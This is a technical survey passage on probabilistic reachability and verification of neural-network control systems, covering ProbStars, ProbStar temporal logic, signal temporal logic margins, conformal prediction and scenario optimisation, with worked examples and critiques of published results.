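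Few of these benchmarks suit ProbStars. Ten of the 12 have nonlinear plants, and the docking benchmark has a tanh controller. The remaining one is VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system that issues advisories for a pilot to climb or descend. It has nine ReLU networks, a linear plant and one-second time steps. The system chooses the advisory with the highest score, and a few linear inequalities could encode this choice in a ProbStar.

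With a fixed rule for the pilot's response, CORA proved VerticalCAS safe for two initial climb rates and found violations for two others. Sasaki and colleagues give no probabilities, so their results don't show whether those violations are common or rare among the initial altitudes.

### Large linear systems without a network

Without a network, the ProbStar never splits, so a single one describes the state at each step. The main problem is then the number of state variables, which can reach thousands in engineering models of structures or circuits. The equations of these models often have the form dx/dt = Mx, whose solution is x(t) = e^(Mt)x(0), where e^(Mt) is the matrix exponential.

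The matrix M is usually sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero, but e^(Mt) usually isn't. For 10,000 variables, e^(Mt) has 100 million entries, which take up 800 megabytes. The analysis rarely needs them all. If the initial star has m basis vectors and the property consists of q inequalities Hx ≤ g, the program only needs the q × m matrix He^(Mt)V and the corresponding vector for the centre.

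Krylov-subspace methods compute these numbers without forming e^(Mt). For one basis vector v, the procedure is:

1. Multiply v repeatedly by M to get v, Mv, M²v and so on, up to j vectors.
2. Convert them into j perpendicular vectors of length 1, the columns of a matrix Q.
3. Compress M into the small matrix S = QᵀMQ, with j rows and j columns.
4. Approximate e^(Mt)v by ‖v‖Qe^(St)e₁, where e₁ is the vector (1, 0, …, 0).

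The program can reuse Q and S for different times. If j is 50, each exponential involves a 50 × 50 matrix instead of one with 10,000 rows. The Arnoldi iteration builds Q for any M. If M is symmetric, the Lanczos iteration builds Q with less work, because it only has to make each new vector perpendicular to the previous two. When the property has fewer inequalities than the star has basis vectors, the program can apply the same procedure to Mᵀ and the rows of H, which requires fewer runs.

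Bak, Tran and Johnson used this approach for yes/no verification in *Numerical Verification of Affine Systems with up to a Billion Dimensions* (2019). The billion-dimensional case depended on especially favourable structure. Liu (2024) extended the approach to ProbStars in a master's thesis supervised by Tran. StarV includes a version of this method, which its developers tested on nine linear systems with up to 10,000 dimensions.

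The resulting sets are approximations, so guaranteeing the probability would also require a bound on the Krylov error. That error normally shrinks as j grows.

An untruncated Gaussian stays Gaussian in a linear system, so the probability that one variable exceeds a limit at one moment is a single value of Φ, and a ProbStar is unnecessary. ProbStars become useful when the initial distribution is truncated or when a property involves several moments. For example, a vibrating structure might be unsafe only if it bends too far at two successive steps. Both states depend on the same α, so the program can combine the inequalities for the two steps and integrate the Gaussian once.

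## Temporal logic over probabilistic reachable sets

Many requirements on a controlled system concern more than one moment. For example, a car may be allowed to follow another too closely if it restores the gap within a second. A temporal logic is a formal language for writing such requirements. In 2025, Hoang-Dung Tran and five co-authors introduced ProbStar Temporal Logic (ProbStarTL) for ProbStar traces. Their paper appeared at HSCC, a conference on systems that combine software with physical processes, and HSCC's *Accepted Papers* (2025) lists it as having passed the repeatability evaluation.

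All the sets in a trace share the same predicate variables α, so a requirement on several time steps becomes conditions on α alone. The Gaussian distribution of α then gives the probability that these conditions hold.

### The language

The simplest formula is a half-space, aᵀx ≤ b, where x is the system's state. In the cruise-control model, for example, the cars are too close when

x_lead − x_ego − 1.4v_ego ≤ 10,

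where x_lead and x_ego are the positions of the car ahead and the following car, and v_ego is the following car's speed. Larger formulas combine half-spaces with the operators below.

| Formula | When it holds at step t |
|---|---|
| ¬φ (not) | φ does not hold at step t |
| φ ∧ ψ (and) | φ and ψ both hold at step t |
| φ ∨ ψ (or) | at least one of them holds at step t |
| ○φ (next) | φ holds at step t + 1 |
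| □[i, j] φ (always) | φ holds at every step from t + i to t + j |
| ◇[i, j] φ (eventually) | φ holds at one or more steps from t + i to t + j |

"Eventually φ" means the same as "not always not φ", so the language needs only one of the two operators. In the slides of his 2025 talk, Tran writes the rule for "always" over steps i to j instead of t + i to t + j, where t is the current step. The two agree at the start of a trace, but a nested operator needs the t because its interval is counted from the step at which the outer operator evaluates it.

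Another common operator is "until". The formula φ U[i, j] ψ holds if ψ holds at some step from t + i to t + j and φ holds at every step from t until then. Tran and colleagues rewrite it with "always" and "eventually". For the interval from 0 to 2, one way to do this is

ψ ∨ (φ ∧ ◇[1, 1] ψ) ∨ (□[0, 1] φ ∧ ◇[2, 2] ψ),

with one part for each step at which ψ might hold.

Every interval must be finite because traces are finite. An engineer can check whether a car stops within 50 steps, but not whether it ever stops. Nested intervals require a longer trace. Checking ◇[0, 30] □[0, 5] φ requires 35 steps after the initial state, since the inner interval might begin at step 30.

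### From a formula to polytopes

StarV turns a formula into a union of ProbStars in two stages. The first uses only the formula, and the second applies the result to each trace. The procedure can run as follows.

1. Move every "not" inwards until it applies to a single half-space. "Not always φ" becomes "eventually not φ", for instance. The negation of aᵀx ≤ b is the opposite half-space.
2. Replace each temporal operator with a list of conditions at particular steps, joined by "and" or "or".
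3. Multiply out the result until it consists of groups of half-spaces, with "and" inside each group and "or" between groups. This is the abstract disjunctive normal form.
4. Take a trace whose state at step t is cₜ + Vₜα. The half-space aᵀx ≤ b at that step becomes the inequality (aᵀVₜ)α ≤ b − aᵀcₜ.
5. For each group, add its inequalities to those of the trace. This gives a ProbStar, which the program drops if it is empty. The union of the rest is the computable disjunctive normal form.

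The opposite half-space is defined by the strict inequality aᵀx > b, but linear programs include the boundary. Including it usually doesn't change the probability, but a ReLU can set a value to exactly zero for many inputs. In the one-dimensional system from the previous section, which halves positive states and leaves negative ones unchanged, the control is 0 whenever the initial state is negative. If the model stored the control as an extra state variable, the condition "control greater than 0" would have probability 0.499, but a program that replaced it with "at least 0" would get 0.997.

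Multiplying out can also produce a very long list. Suppose the gap must be safe at least once in every five-step window, for ten successive windows. The formula is □[0, 9] ◇[0, 4] φ. The gap can be safe at any of the five steps in each window, which makes 5¹⁰ ≈ 9.8 million groups. The negation, ◇[0, 9] □[0, 4] ¬φ, has only ten groups. Since the probabilities of a formula and its negation add up to the total input mass, a program could compute whichever has fewer groups and subtract from the total if necessary.

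### The probability of a union

The sets that come from different traces overlap only on boundaries, so their probabilities add. Within one trace they can overlap substantially, because the same initial state may satisfy a formula in several ways. If a trace yields the sets S₁, …, Sₙ, the probability of their union is

P(S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ) = Σ P(Sᵢ) − Σ P(Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ) + Σ P(Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ ∩ Sₖ) − …,

where the second sum runs over all pairs, the third over all triples, and so on. This is the inclusion-exclusion formula. An intersection simply collects the inequalities of its members, so each term is another Gaussian integral over a polytope.

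Only the positive trace contributes to the probability that the state of the one-dimensional system exceeds 0.5 at step 1 or step 2. On this trace, the state is α/2 at step 1 and α/4 at step 2, with α between 0 and 3.

| Condition | Values of α | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| State above 0.5 at step 1 | 1 to 3 | 0.1573 |
| State above 0.5 at step 2 | 2 to 3 | 0.0214 |
| Both | 2 to 3 | 0.0214 |

The answer is 0.1573 + 0.0214 − 0.0214 = 0.1573. Treating the two steps as independent would give 0.1753, which is too high because every state above 0.5 at step 2 was already above it at step 1.

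With n sets, the formula has 2ⁿ − 1 terms. For 11 sets that is 2,047, but for 31 it is more than two billion, which would take about 25 days at a millisecond each. If two sets don't overlap, the program can skip every larger intersection that involves both.

Some bounds on the probability of the union take less computation. Tran points out that this probability is at least that of the most probable set and at most the sum of the sets' probabilities. In the example these bounds are 0.1573 and 0.1787. The lower bound is exact here because one set contains the other. Eleven nearly identical sets would also give a good lower bound, but the sum would be about 11 times too high. If the sets did not overlap at all, the sum would be exact and the lower bound poor. With several traces, one computes both bounds for each trace, then adds the lower bounds and the upper bounds separately.

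The full formula also magnifies numerical error. Suppose the sets overlap so much that every intersection is about as probable as the union, and that each integral has an independent error of 0.1%. The terms largely cancel because their signs alternate, but their errors accumulate. The error in the result is typically about 4.5% for 11 sets and 145% for 21 sets. With 21 sets, the result would be useless even if the program could finish the computation.

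The formula is often unnecessary. The negation of "the state exceeds 0.5 at step 1 or step 2" is a single group, "at most 0.5 at both steps". On the positive trace, this means α is between 0 and 1, which has probability 0.3413. Subtracting this from the whole trace's probability of 0.4987 gives 0.1573, the probability that the trace satisfies the original condition. One extra integral per trace is therefore enough for any temporal formula of the form "a half-space condition holds at some step", however long the interval.

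Negation helps less when a condition must hold for several steps. For example, ◇[0, T] □[0, 5] φ requires φ to hold for six steps in a row, starting no later than step T. This formula has T + 1 groups, one for each starting step, but its negation has 6^(T+1). A better approach is to keep the original formula and add to each group the requirement that φ fail at the step before the run starts, except when the run starts at step 0. This leaves the union unchanged, but two runs must now start at least seven steps apart, so most intersections are empty.

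| T | Terms in the plain formula | Terms when counting only beginnings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,047 | 21 |
| 20 | about 2.1 million | 210 |
| 30 | about 2.1 billion | 2,036 |

Neither the slides nor the StarV paper describes this shortcut, and StarV's exact algorithm may or may not use something like it. Tran and colleagues say the exact algorithm requires a lot of computation, and they provide an approximate one that finds only a lower and an upper bound. If the program also filtered out improbable branches while building the traces, the upper bound must include their probability too.

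### Measuring a margin instead

Signal temporal logic (STL) is the most widely used logic for such systems. It has much the same operators as ProbStarTL, but engineers often use it to compute robustness, the margin by which a single run avoids violating the formula. *pacSTL* (2025) notes that standard STL cannot incorporate uncertainty.

For a condition such as x ≥ 0.5, the margin is x − 0.5. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest margin over its interval, and "eventually" takes the largest. A positive result means the run satisfies the formula.

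If the one-dimensional system starts at 1.5, its state is 0.75 at step 1 and 0.375 at step 2. For the formula "at least 0.5 at step 1 or step 2", the margins at the two steps are 0.25 and −0.125, and the run's margin is the larger of the two, 0.25. Over all initial states from −3 to 3, the margin ranges from −3.5 to 1, so some initial states satisfy the formula and others do not. The probability of satisfying it, only about 16%, cannot be determined from this range, because the range is the same for every distribution over those states.

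A probability also leaves out the margin by which a formula is satisfied. If every initial state satisfies the formula, the probability is the full input mass whether the smallest margin is a metre or a millimetre. An engineer who doubts the plant model would want to know that margin. But margins depend on units. Rewriting a condition in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its margin by 100, and a formula that combines distances with speeds mixes scales that have no natural conversion between them.

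Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties*, compute the range of the margin with tools made for neural networks. Their method depends on the fact that ReLUs can express a minimum exactly:

min(x, y) = ½[ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(−x − y) − ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(y − x)].

Changing the last two minus signs to plus signs gives the maximum. Any STL formula with bounded intervals can therefore be written as a ReLU network with fixed weights and no training. To find the smallest of many values, the network compares them in pairs, then compares the smaller values from each pair, and repeats this until one remains. An "always" over 51 steps needs six rounds of comparisons.

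A second network computes the run, with one block per time step. Each block calculates the next state and passes on copies of all the earlier states. Joining the two networks gives one large network whose input is the initial state and whose output is the margin. If a reachability tool proves that the output is always positive, the formula holds from every initial state.

With this method, the plant can be a ReLU network learned from data, whereas StarV's ProbStar methods need a linear plant. For controllers with curved activation functions, Hashemi and colleagues offer another technique, which uses a limit L on how fast the margin can change with the initial state. If the margin is 2 at one initial state and L is 10, the margin is positive at every initial state less than 0.2 away. A program can cover the whole initial set by checking enough sample points this way.

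Their formula for the minimum can make an exact tool split on the signs of both x + y and x − y, though only the sign of x − y affects the answer. Passing x + y through a neuron without a ReLU would remove the needless split, and their network already uses such neurons to copy values from layer to layer.

One could also send a ProbStar through the combined network and add up the probabilities of the branches with a positive margin. Branches do not overlap, so this would need no inclusion-exclusion. In the one-dimensional example, the margin at step 1 is the larger one throughout the positive trace, so the network's output there is α/2 − 0.5. This is positive when α exceeds 1, and a single integral again gives 0.1573. However, comparing margins can split a trace into many more pieces.

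### The cruise-control comparison

Tran and colleagues compared ProbStarTL with the neurosymbolic method on the learning-based cruise control, testing a property, labelled φ₃, that Hashemi and colleagues had used. Bardh Hoxha and Georgios Fainekos are co-authors of both methods, which makes a careless setup of the older one less likely. The tests ran on an eight-core iMac.

| Steps | ProbStarTL result | ProbStarTL time | Neurosymbolic margin | Neurosymbolic time | Ratio of times |
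|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9512 | 1.8 s | 26.9 to 48.2 | 13.5 s | 7.6 |
| 20 | 0.9512 | 5.9 s | 26.9 to 48.2 | 76.0 s | 12.9 |
| 30 | 0.9512 | 9.1 s | 26.9 to 48.2 | 137.2 s | 15.0 |
| 50 | 0.9512 | 29.0 s | 24.1 to 44.3 | 356.7 s | 12.3 |

ProbStarTL was faster at every length. Tran and colleagues attribute this to keeping reachability separate from the property check. StarV computes the traces once and then adds a few inequalities to each, while the neurosymbolic method must propagate sets through both the controller and the formula's network. The separation should help even more with several properties, since they can all use the same traces. The comparison covers only one controller and one property, so it does not show how the runtime ratio would change for a formula with many overlapping groups.

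The smallest margin is 24.1, so every initial state satisfies φ₃ for all 50 steps. Assuming that both methods started from the same initial set, 0.9512 therefore does not mean that the cruise control breaks the property about 5% of the time.

The missing 5% is most likely the probability outside the initial set. StarV does not divide by the input mass, and a Gaussian variable lies within 2.5 standard deviations of its mean with probability 0.98758. Four independent variables all do so with probability

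0.98758⁴ ≈ 0.9512,

which matches the published figure to four digits. Four is also a natural number of uncertain inputs for this model, namely the positions and speeds of the two cars, with their initial accelerations fixed. Among cuts at 2, 2.5 or 3 standard deviations, no other number of variables up to the model's six gives 0.9512. The paper does not list the distribution, so this remains an inference, but it also explains why the result is the same at every length. StarV's results for P3 and P4 on the collision-avoidance networks follow the same pattern.

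Dividing the result by the input mass therefore gives 1 in all four runs. The two methods agree, as Tran and colleagues report, but on a property that always holds. The experiment is a fair test of speed but a weak test of the probabilities, because any program that kept all its traces and found no violations would have produced the same number.

### A probability that rises and then falls

The doubtful cruise-control probabilities in Tran's talk, which fall between T = 20 and T = 30, are for the formula

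◇[0, T] (too close ∧ □[0, 5] too close).

The first "too close" is redundant, because the inner "always" already includes the current step. The reported ranges are:

| T | Probability |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3.37 × 10⁻⁹ to 3.41 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 20 | 0.01902 to 0.01907 |
| 30 | 0.0121 to 0.0125 |

The true probability of this formula cannot fall as T grows. However, the slide describes a different property in words: if the cars are at an unsafe distance, they remain so for the next five steps. Applied at every step up to T, this would be an "always" formula, whose probability can fall as T grows but cannot rise. The probability reported rises between T = 10 and T = 20 and falls afterwards, so neither reading fits all three reported values.

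Filtering reduces only the lower bound if the program accounts for it correctly, so at T = 30 the upper bound should still be at least 0.01902, but it is only 0.0125. The missing probability is at least 0.0065, about 16 times the width of the published range. This could happen if the program deleted traces without recording their full probability. StarV's filtered result for P3 on network 1-7 has a smaller gap of the same kind.

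Inclusion-exclusion may also have introduced errors, since with 21 heavily overlapping sets, small integration errors can become as large as the answer. The runs may have used different initial distributions, or the slide may contain a copying mistake. The narrow ranges suggest that they did not come from the largest-term and sum bounds, which nearly coincide only if a single starting step accounts for almost all the probability within each trace.

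Sampling could show which value is wrong, because events with probabilities of 0.019 and 0.012 are common enough to estimate by simulation. Among 100,000 simulated runs, about 1,900 would satisfy the formula if the probability were 0.019, and about 1,230 if it were 0.0123, with standard deviations of about 43 and 35. Each run needs 35 steps at T = 30, so 100,000 runs need 3.5 million controller evaluations. These would take less than 80 seconds at the speed of StarV's sampling test on the larger collision-avoidance networks.

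## Conformal and data-driven variants

ProbStars require a Gaussian, and in a feedback loop they also require a linear model of the plant. Many engineers have only sensor readings, recorded runs, or a simulator whose equations they can't inspect. They can estimate the Gaussian and the model from data and then use ProbStars, or they can use conformal prediction, which assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution but gives a set instead of a violation probability.

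### ProbStars built from sensor data

Pramanik, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Perception-based Runtime Monitoring and Verification for Human-Robot Construction Systems*, compute a robot's collision risk while it drives. Their simulated robot delivers materials in an apartment under construction, where people are working. The program repeats these steps:

1. Find workers in the camera image with an object detector. Average the matching points from the depth camera to get each worker's position.
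2. Estimate the worker's position and velocity with a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements with a model of motion.
3. Build one ProbStar around the robot's measured position and another around the worker's.
4. Move both forward six time steps with affine maps. The robot's motion becomes linear because the program treats its current heading as fixed.
5. At each step, intersect the robot's ProbStar with a half-space that stands for the worker, and compute the probability of the intersection.

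In one encounter, the probability of hitting the worker rose from 0.9% one step ahead to 96.8% six steps ahead. The reachability analysis took 0.03 seconds on average, compared with 0.22 seconds for detecting people and 0.30 seconds for locating them. The program runs the analysis only when something is within 1.25 metres, which cut the total reachability time by 57% to 68%.

The sensors determine the centre of the Gaussian behind these percentages, but not its spread. Pramanik and colleagues give each predicate variable a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, truncate it at 4.5, and scale it by the size of the body, which is 1.79 metres for a worker. If the basis vectors are 1.79 metres long, as the description suggests, the worker's ProbStar extends about eight metres in every direction, although the Kalman filter's typical error in the navigation tests was only 0.20 to 0.27 metres.

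Suppose the program places a worker 1.25 metres straight ahead, and a collision means coming within half a metre. The probability of a collision is about 0.0009 if the standard deviation is 0.24 metres, and 0.17, nearly 200 times higher, if it is 1.79 metres. The Gaussian should describe only the uncertainty about a person's position, with their size accounted for in the definition of a collision.

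Overestimating the spread makes this robot too cautious, but underestimating it is dangerous. If the true standard deviation were 0.5 metres and the program used 0.24, it would still compute a probability of 0.0009, when the real one would be 0.067. The published pseudocode could cause such an underestimate, though the program itself may work differently. The pseudocode moves the worker's ProbStar forward by repeating the Kalman filter's correction step, which pulls the estimate towards the latest measurement. With a gain of 0.5, six repetitions divide the spread in position by 64, although a forecast should become less certain further into the future.

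Estimating the spread from data would be better than choosing it, but small errors in the estimate can still change tail probabilities a lot. A standard deviation estimated from 30 measurements is typically off by about 13%. If the unsafe region starts four estimated standard deviations away and the true standard deviation is 13% larger, the violation probability is 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ instead of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

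A single spread may also be wrong for most situations. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) points out that a lidar detector can work well for nearby traffic and very badly for distant or partly hidden vehicles. It uses an error model, trained on real sensor data, in which the errors depend on the situation. Such a model need not be Gaussian, so a ProbStar may be unable to represent it.

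If the Gaussian is wrong but the motion model is right, the sets are correct but their probabilities are wrong. StarV's upper and lower bounds don't cover this error, because they account only for deleted branches and inputs outside the box. If the motion model is wrong, the sets can miss places the worker will reach, so a collision probability of zero is not evidence of safety. Pramanik and colleagues compare the predicted positions with the real ones, but don't compare the collision probabilities with how often collisions happen.

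Brown and colleagues (2025) apply runtime ProbStars to vehicles. In the StarV paper, Tran and colleagues say that both projects are finished but not yet fully integrated into the tool. They plan for StarV to derive linear models of people and vehicles from lidar and camera data alone.

### From recorded runs to a set

Conformal prediction doesn't try to estimate the distribution. It measures how wrong a model was on runs that the model had not seen, and then allows for errors of that size. Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2025), in *PCA-DDReach*, build on a procedure they had published a year earlier. For a permitted failure probability ε, it works as follows:

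1. Record runs of the system from random initial states, and set N of them aside.
2. Train a ReLU network on the other runs to predict all later states from the initial state. This network is the surrogate.
3. Compute a star set that contains every run the surrogate can predict from the permitted initial states.
4. On each held-out run, measure the surrogate's error in every state variable at every time step. Divide each error by a scale fixed in advance, and keep the largest result as the run's score.
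5. Sort the N scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call it q.
6. Enlarge the star in every direction by q times the corresponding scale.

A new run then stays inside the enlarged set at every time step with probability at least 1 − ε.

The proof requires the held-out runs and the new run to come independently from the same source. The new run's score is then equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking, so it is at most q with probability at least 1 − ε. When it is, the real run differs from the surrogate's prediction by no more than the enlargement, and the prediction lies in the star.

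A poor surrogate makes the set larger but doesn't invalidate the guarantee. Relaxation doesn't invalidate it either, because the star is used here only as a bounding set and needs no probability distribution over its points. Taking the largest error over the whole run makes the guarantee cover all time steps at once. If each of 50 steps had its own 99% guarantee instead, up to half of all runs could leave the set at some step.

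Suppose an engineer has only noisy recorded runs of the earlier one-dimensional system, which halves positive states and leaves negative ones unchanged. The surrogate's star at step 2 extends from −3 to 0.75. With 999 held-out runs and ε = 0.01, q is the 990th smallest score. If that corresponds to an error of 0.2, the enlarged set extends from −3.2 to 0.95. If states above 1 are unsafe, this set contains no unsafe states, so the violation probability at step 2 is at most 1%.

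### What the guarantee averages over

The 99% in this example is an average over new runs and over possible collections of held-out runs. An engineer has only one such collection, and its q may be too small by chance. The coverage, the share of future runs that the set contains, therefore varies between collections.

If the program ignores the k largest of the N scores and sets q to the largest that remains, the probability that a new score is at most q follows a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution. With 999 held-out runs and q set to the 990th smallest score, k is 9 and the distribution is Beta(990, 10), which has a mean of 0.99 and a standard deviation of 0.003. The true probability is below the intended 99% in about 46% of such collections of 999 runs.

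An engineer can ask for more certainty by choosing a larger q. Lin and Bansal (2024), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, give the condition for the failure probability to be at most ε with confidence 1 − β:

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ (N choose i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β.

The left-hand side is the probability of at most k failures in N runs if the true failure probability were exactly ε. For ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence, k can be at most 4, so the program must use the 995th score instead of the 990th.

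Even with this extra confidence, the guarantee is an average over initial states. It would still hold if every run from 1% of the initial states left the set and all other runs stayed inside. An engineer who cares about a particular initial state needs held-out runs that start there.

### Rotating the errors

The 2024 procedure puts a box around the surrogate's errors, centred at zero with sides parallel to the state variables' axes. This box is larger than necessary when errors have a consistent bias or tend to occur together. PCA-DDReach centres the box at the average training error and aligns its sides using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the errors vary most. It scales each side by the largest training error in that direction. It then computes the scores from separate held-out runs, because reusing the training runs would break the guarantee.

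Hashemi and colleagues show smaller sets in their plots but don't report the ratio of sizes. To illustrate the possible gain, suppose the errors in two cars' positions are Gaussian, each with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and that their correlation is 0.95. The table compares boxes that each contain 95% of the errors.

| | Sides along the positions | Sides along the principal directions |
|---|---|---|
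| Area | 17.1 m² | 6.2 m² |
| Largest error in one car's position | 2.07 m | 2.56 m |
| Largest error in the gap between the cars | 4.14 m | 0.71 m |

The rotated box has just over a third of the area, and its bound on the error in the gap is almost six times as tight. But it extends further along each position axis because its long side runs diagonally. A rotated box can therefore make properties of a single state variable harder to prove.

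The second change is that Hashemi and colleagues split the run into segments and train a small surrogate network to predict each segment directly from the initial state. A single network for the whole run becomes so large that exact reachability is impractical, while a small network that predicts one step at a time would accumulate errors. The segment networks are independent, so they can be trained in parallel.

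| | Hovering quadcopter | Quadcopter visiting goals | Powertrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | 12 | 12 | 27 |
| Time steps analysed | 100 | 4,501 | 4,000 |
| Intended coverage | 99.99% | 99.99% | 95% |
| Networks trained | 100 | 451 | 400 |
| Average training time per network | 39.6 s | 33.7 s | 40.6 s |
| Average time per reachable set | 1.43 s, exact | 0.030 s, exact | 0.064 s, relaxed |
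| Training runs | 42,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Held-out runs | 20,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |

In the last two experiments, Hashemi and colleagues trained a network for every tenth step and interpolated between them for the rest. The guarantee still holds because the held-out scores include any error from the interpolation. The powertrain's initial set was too large for exact reachability, so they used relaxed stars for it.

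With 20,000 held-out runs and an intended coverage of 99.99%, the rule selects the 19,999th score, the second largest. The Beta distribution then gives a 41% chance that the true coverage for this score is below 99.99%. With 95% confidence, one can claim only that the coverage is at least 99.976%.

### A bound and an estimate

When a conformal set doesn't touch the unsafe region, the violation probability can be anywhere from zero to ε. When the set does touch the unsafe region, the probability could still be zero, because the set may contain states that no real run reaches.

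The one-dimensional system shows how much information can be lost. Without noise, its state at step 2 exceeds 0.5 with a probability of about 0.021. Suppose states above 0.5 are unsafe and the engineer can accept a violation probability of 5%. The system meets this requirement, but the surrogate's star includes predictions from very improbable initial states and reaches 0.75 before any enlargement. The conformal set therefore overlaps the unsafe region for every choice of ε.

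Applying conformal prediction directly to the state at step 2 avoids this problem. About 95% of runs end up below 0.41, so with enough held-out runs the calculation would certify the requirement. It would have to be repeated for each new property, while the same reachable set can be used to check many.

The permitted failure probability also determines how much data the method needs. There are only N scores, so the position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ can't exceed N, which means N ≥ 1/ε − 1. Certifying ε = 10⁻⁵ therefore takes at least 99,999 held-out runs. At that minimum, q is the largest score, and there is still a 37% chance that new scores exceed it more often than once in 100,000.

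Plain sampling has a similar limit. If n independent runs produce no violations, the violation probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is because a system with a violation probability of 3/n would produce no violations in n runs only about 5% of the time. This is the k = 0 case of Lin and Bansal's inequality.

| ε | Held-out runs for average coverage | Runs without a failure for 95% confidence |
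|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 299 |
| 10⁻³ | 999 | 2,995 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 9,999 | 29,956 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 99,999 | 299,572 |

For a single property, the surrogate and its star don't reduce the number of runs. An engineer who can already simulate the system may as well count violations, which also gives an estimate of the violation probability. The conformal set is more useful when the properties may change later, or when the engineer wants to see which states the system can reach.

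ProbStars can produce much smaller violation probabilities, such as StarV's 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ for P2 on network 5-3. Sampling would take about 1.7 billion runs without a violation to establish an upper bound that low, but the bound would have a statistical guarantee, which StarV's value lacks.

### The same threshold from scenario optimisation

Control engineers used scenario optimisation to derive guarantees from samples before conformal prediction became popular. Scenario optimisation finds the best solution that satisfies a set of randomly sampled constraints, then bounds the probability that this solution violates a newly sampled constraint. Some versions can discard a few constraints, but the guarantee is then weaker.

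Lin and Bansal prove that split conformal prediction, which uses held-out data, is a special case of scenario optimization. The corresponding scenario problem discards the k largest scores and finds the smallest number g that is at least as large as every remaining score. The solution is the largest remaining score, which is the conformal threshold q. Both theories also give the same inequality for its confidence.

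The inequality also holds for a set chosen before sampling, with k as the number of failures in the sample. In that case it gives the classical exact confidence limit for a proportion. Lin and Bansal loosely describe the safe fraction of such a set as following a Beta distribution. That fraction is a fixed number, but their confidence limit is still valid.

They applied the method to a problem with three cars that must avoid one another. A neural network had learned which initial states are safe, but it made occasional mistakes. In 3,684,118 simulated runs from states it had classified as safe, 731 ended in a collision. This gives 90% confidence that at least 99.979% of the states the network classifies as safe are safe.

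An earlier method by Lin and Bansal accepted only regions with no observed failures, so a few network errors could make it discard a large region. Allowing some failures made the certified region about 45% larger, while the guaranteed safety level fell from 99.999% to 99.974%. They also retrained the network on simulated outcomes to correct its errors. For a rocket landing while avoiding no-go zones, only the retrained network gave a region that was 99.99% safe.

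### When conditions change

All these guarantees assume that future runs come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. This assumption can fail if a simulator has too little noise or a real machine wears out. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision based Autonomy* (2025) similarly criticizes methods for camera-based systems because their guarantees often depend on bounded errors or a single known distribution.

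Robust conformal prediction allows for a change of limited size. It measures the change by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the scores in the simulator and in reality differ by at most τ in this sense, the program takes the score in position

⌈(N + 1)(1 + 1/N)(1 − ε + τ)⌉.

In the powertrain experiment, ε was 0.05, τ was 0.04 and N was 10,000, so the program used the 9,902nd score instead of the 9,501st. Allowing for the change in distribution took up most of the permitted 5% and left only about 1% for ordinary errors.

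If τ is at least as large as ε, the position exceeds N and the method can't give a finite set, however many runs are available. Moving the mean of a Gaussian by a tenth of a standard deviation changes the distribution by 0.04 in total variation. For ε = 10⁻⁵, the mean could move by only about 1/40,000 of a standard deviation before τ reached ε, so a guarantee at that level would require an almost perfect simulator.

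The method also needs a value for τ. Hashemi and colleagues assumed that the real powertrain had 20% more noise variance than the simulated one, and stated without a derivation that τ = 0.04 was a valid limit. For a single Gaussian error, a 20% increase in variance gives a total variation of 0.044, slightly above that limit. The limit could still hold for their scores if much of the surrogate's error is unrelated to the noise. But each score is the largest of many errors, which could make the total variation larger.

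*Distributionally Robust Statistical Verification with Imprecise Neural Networks* (Dutta, Caprio and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this approach from adaptive conformal prediction, which adjusts the threshold as data from the new conditions arrive. Adaptive methods don't need τ in advance, but they need observations of the changed system, which may not be available before deployment.

Their own method aims for a guarantee that covers a whole family of distributions from the start. It trains several networks to predict a performance score from the initial state. A verification tool finds the initial state where the networks disagree most, and the method then simulates more runs near that state and retrains the networks. After several rounds, the tool finds the lowest prediction in the explored regions. Subtracting λβ from this value, where β is an error term, gives a lower bound on performance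 that should hold with probability at least 1 − 1/λ.

The guarantee covers every mixture (1 − α)P + αQ, where P is a distribution over the explored regions, Q is any distribution on the state space, and the user chooses α. Each such mixture is within α of P in total variation. Very small failure probabilities are difficult here too, because reducing the permitted failure probability from 1% to 10⁻⁵ multiplies λ by 1,000 and, with the same β, multiplies the subtracted margin by 1,000 as well.

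### Temporal properties without a known distribution

ProbStarTL computes the probability of a temporal property from a known Gaussian. *pacSTL* instead handles temporal properties with sampled reachable sets. These sets are "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that, with confidence 1 − β, they contain an entire new run with probability at least 1 − ε.

For each condition in the formula, such as a minimum height, the program finds the smallest and largest margins over the reachable set at every time step. It then combines these ranges using the usual rules of signal temporal logic. If the final range is entirely positive, the system satisfies the formula with probability at least 1 − ε. If it's entirely negative, the system violates the formula with at least that probability. If it includes both positive and negative values, the result is inconclusive.

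In one test, a simulated quadrotor had to stay below 1.5 metres, remain above 0.85 metres after the first second, and avoid moving and rotating fast at the same time. The researchers built the reachable sets from 1,500 runs and tested them on another 1,500, with β = 10⁻⁹. For comparison, they computed the range of the formula's margin directly from the same numbers of runs.

| | Reachable sets | Margin computed directly |
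|---|---|---|
| Range of the margin | 0.035 to 0.131 | 0.063 to 0.120 |
| Limit on the probability of leaving the range | 9.1% | 2.2% |
| Time | 0.4 s | 6.6 s |

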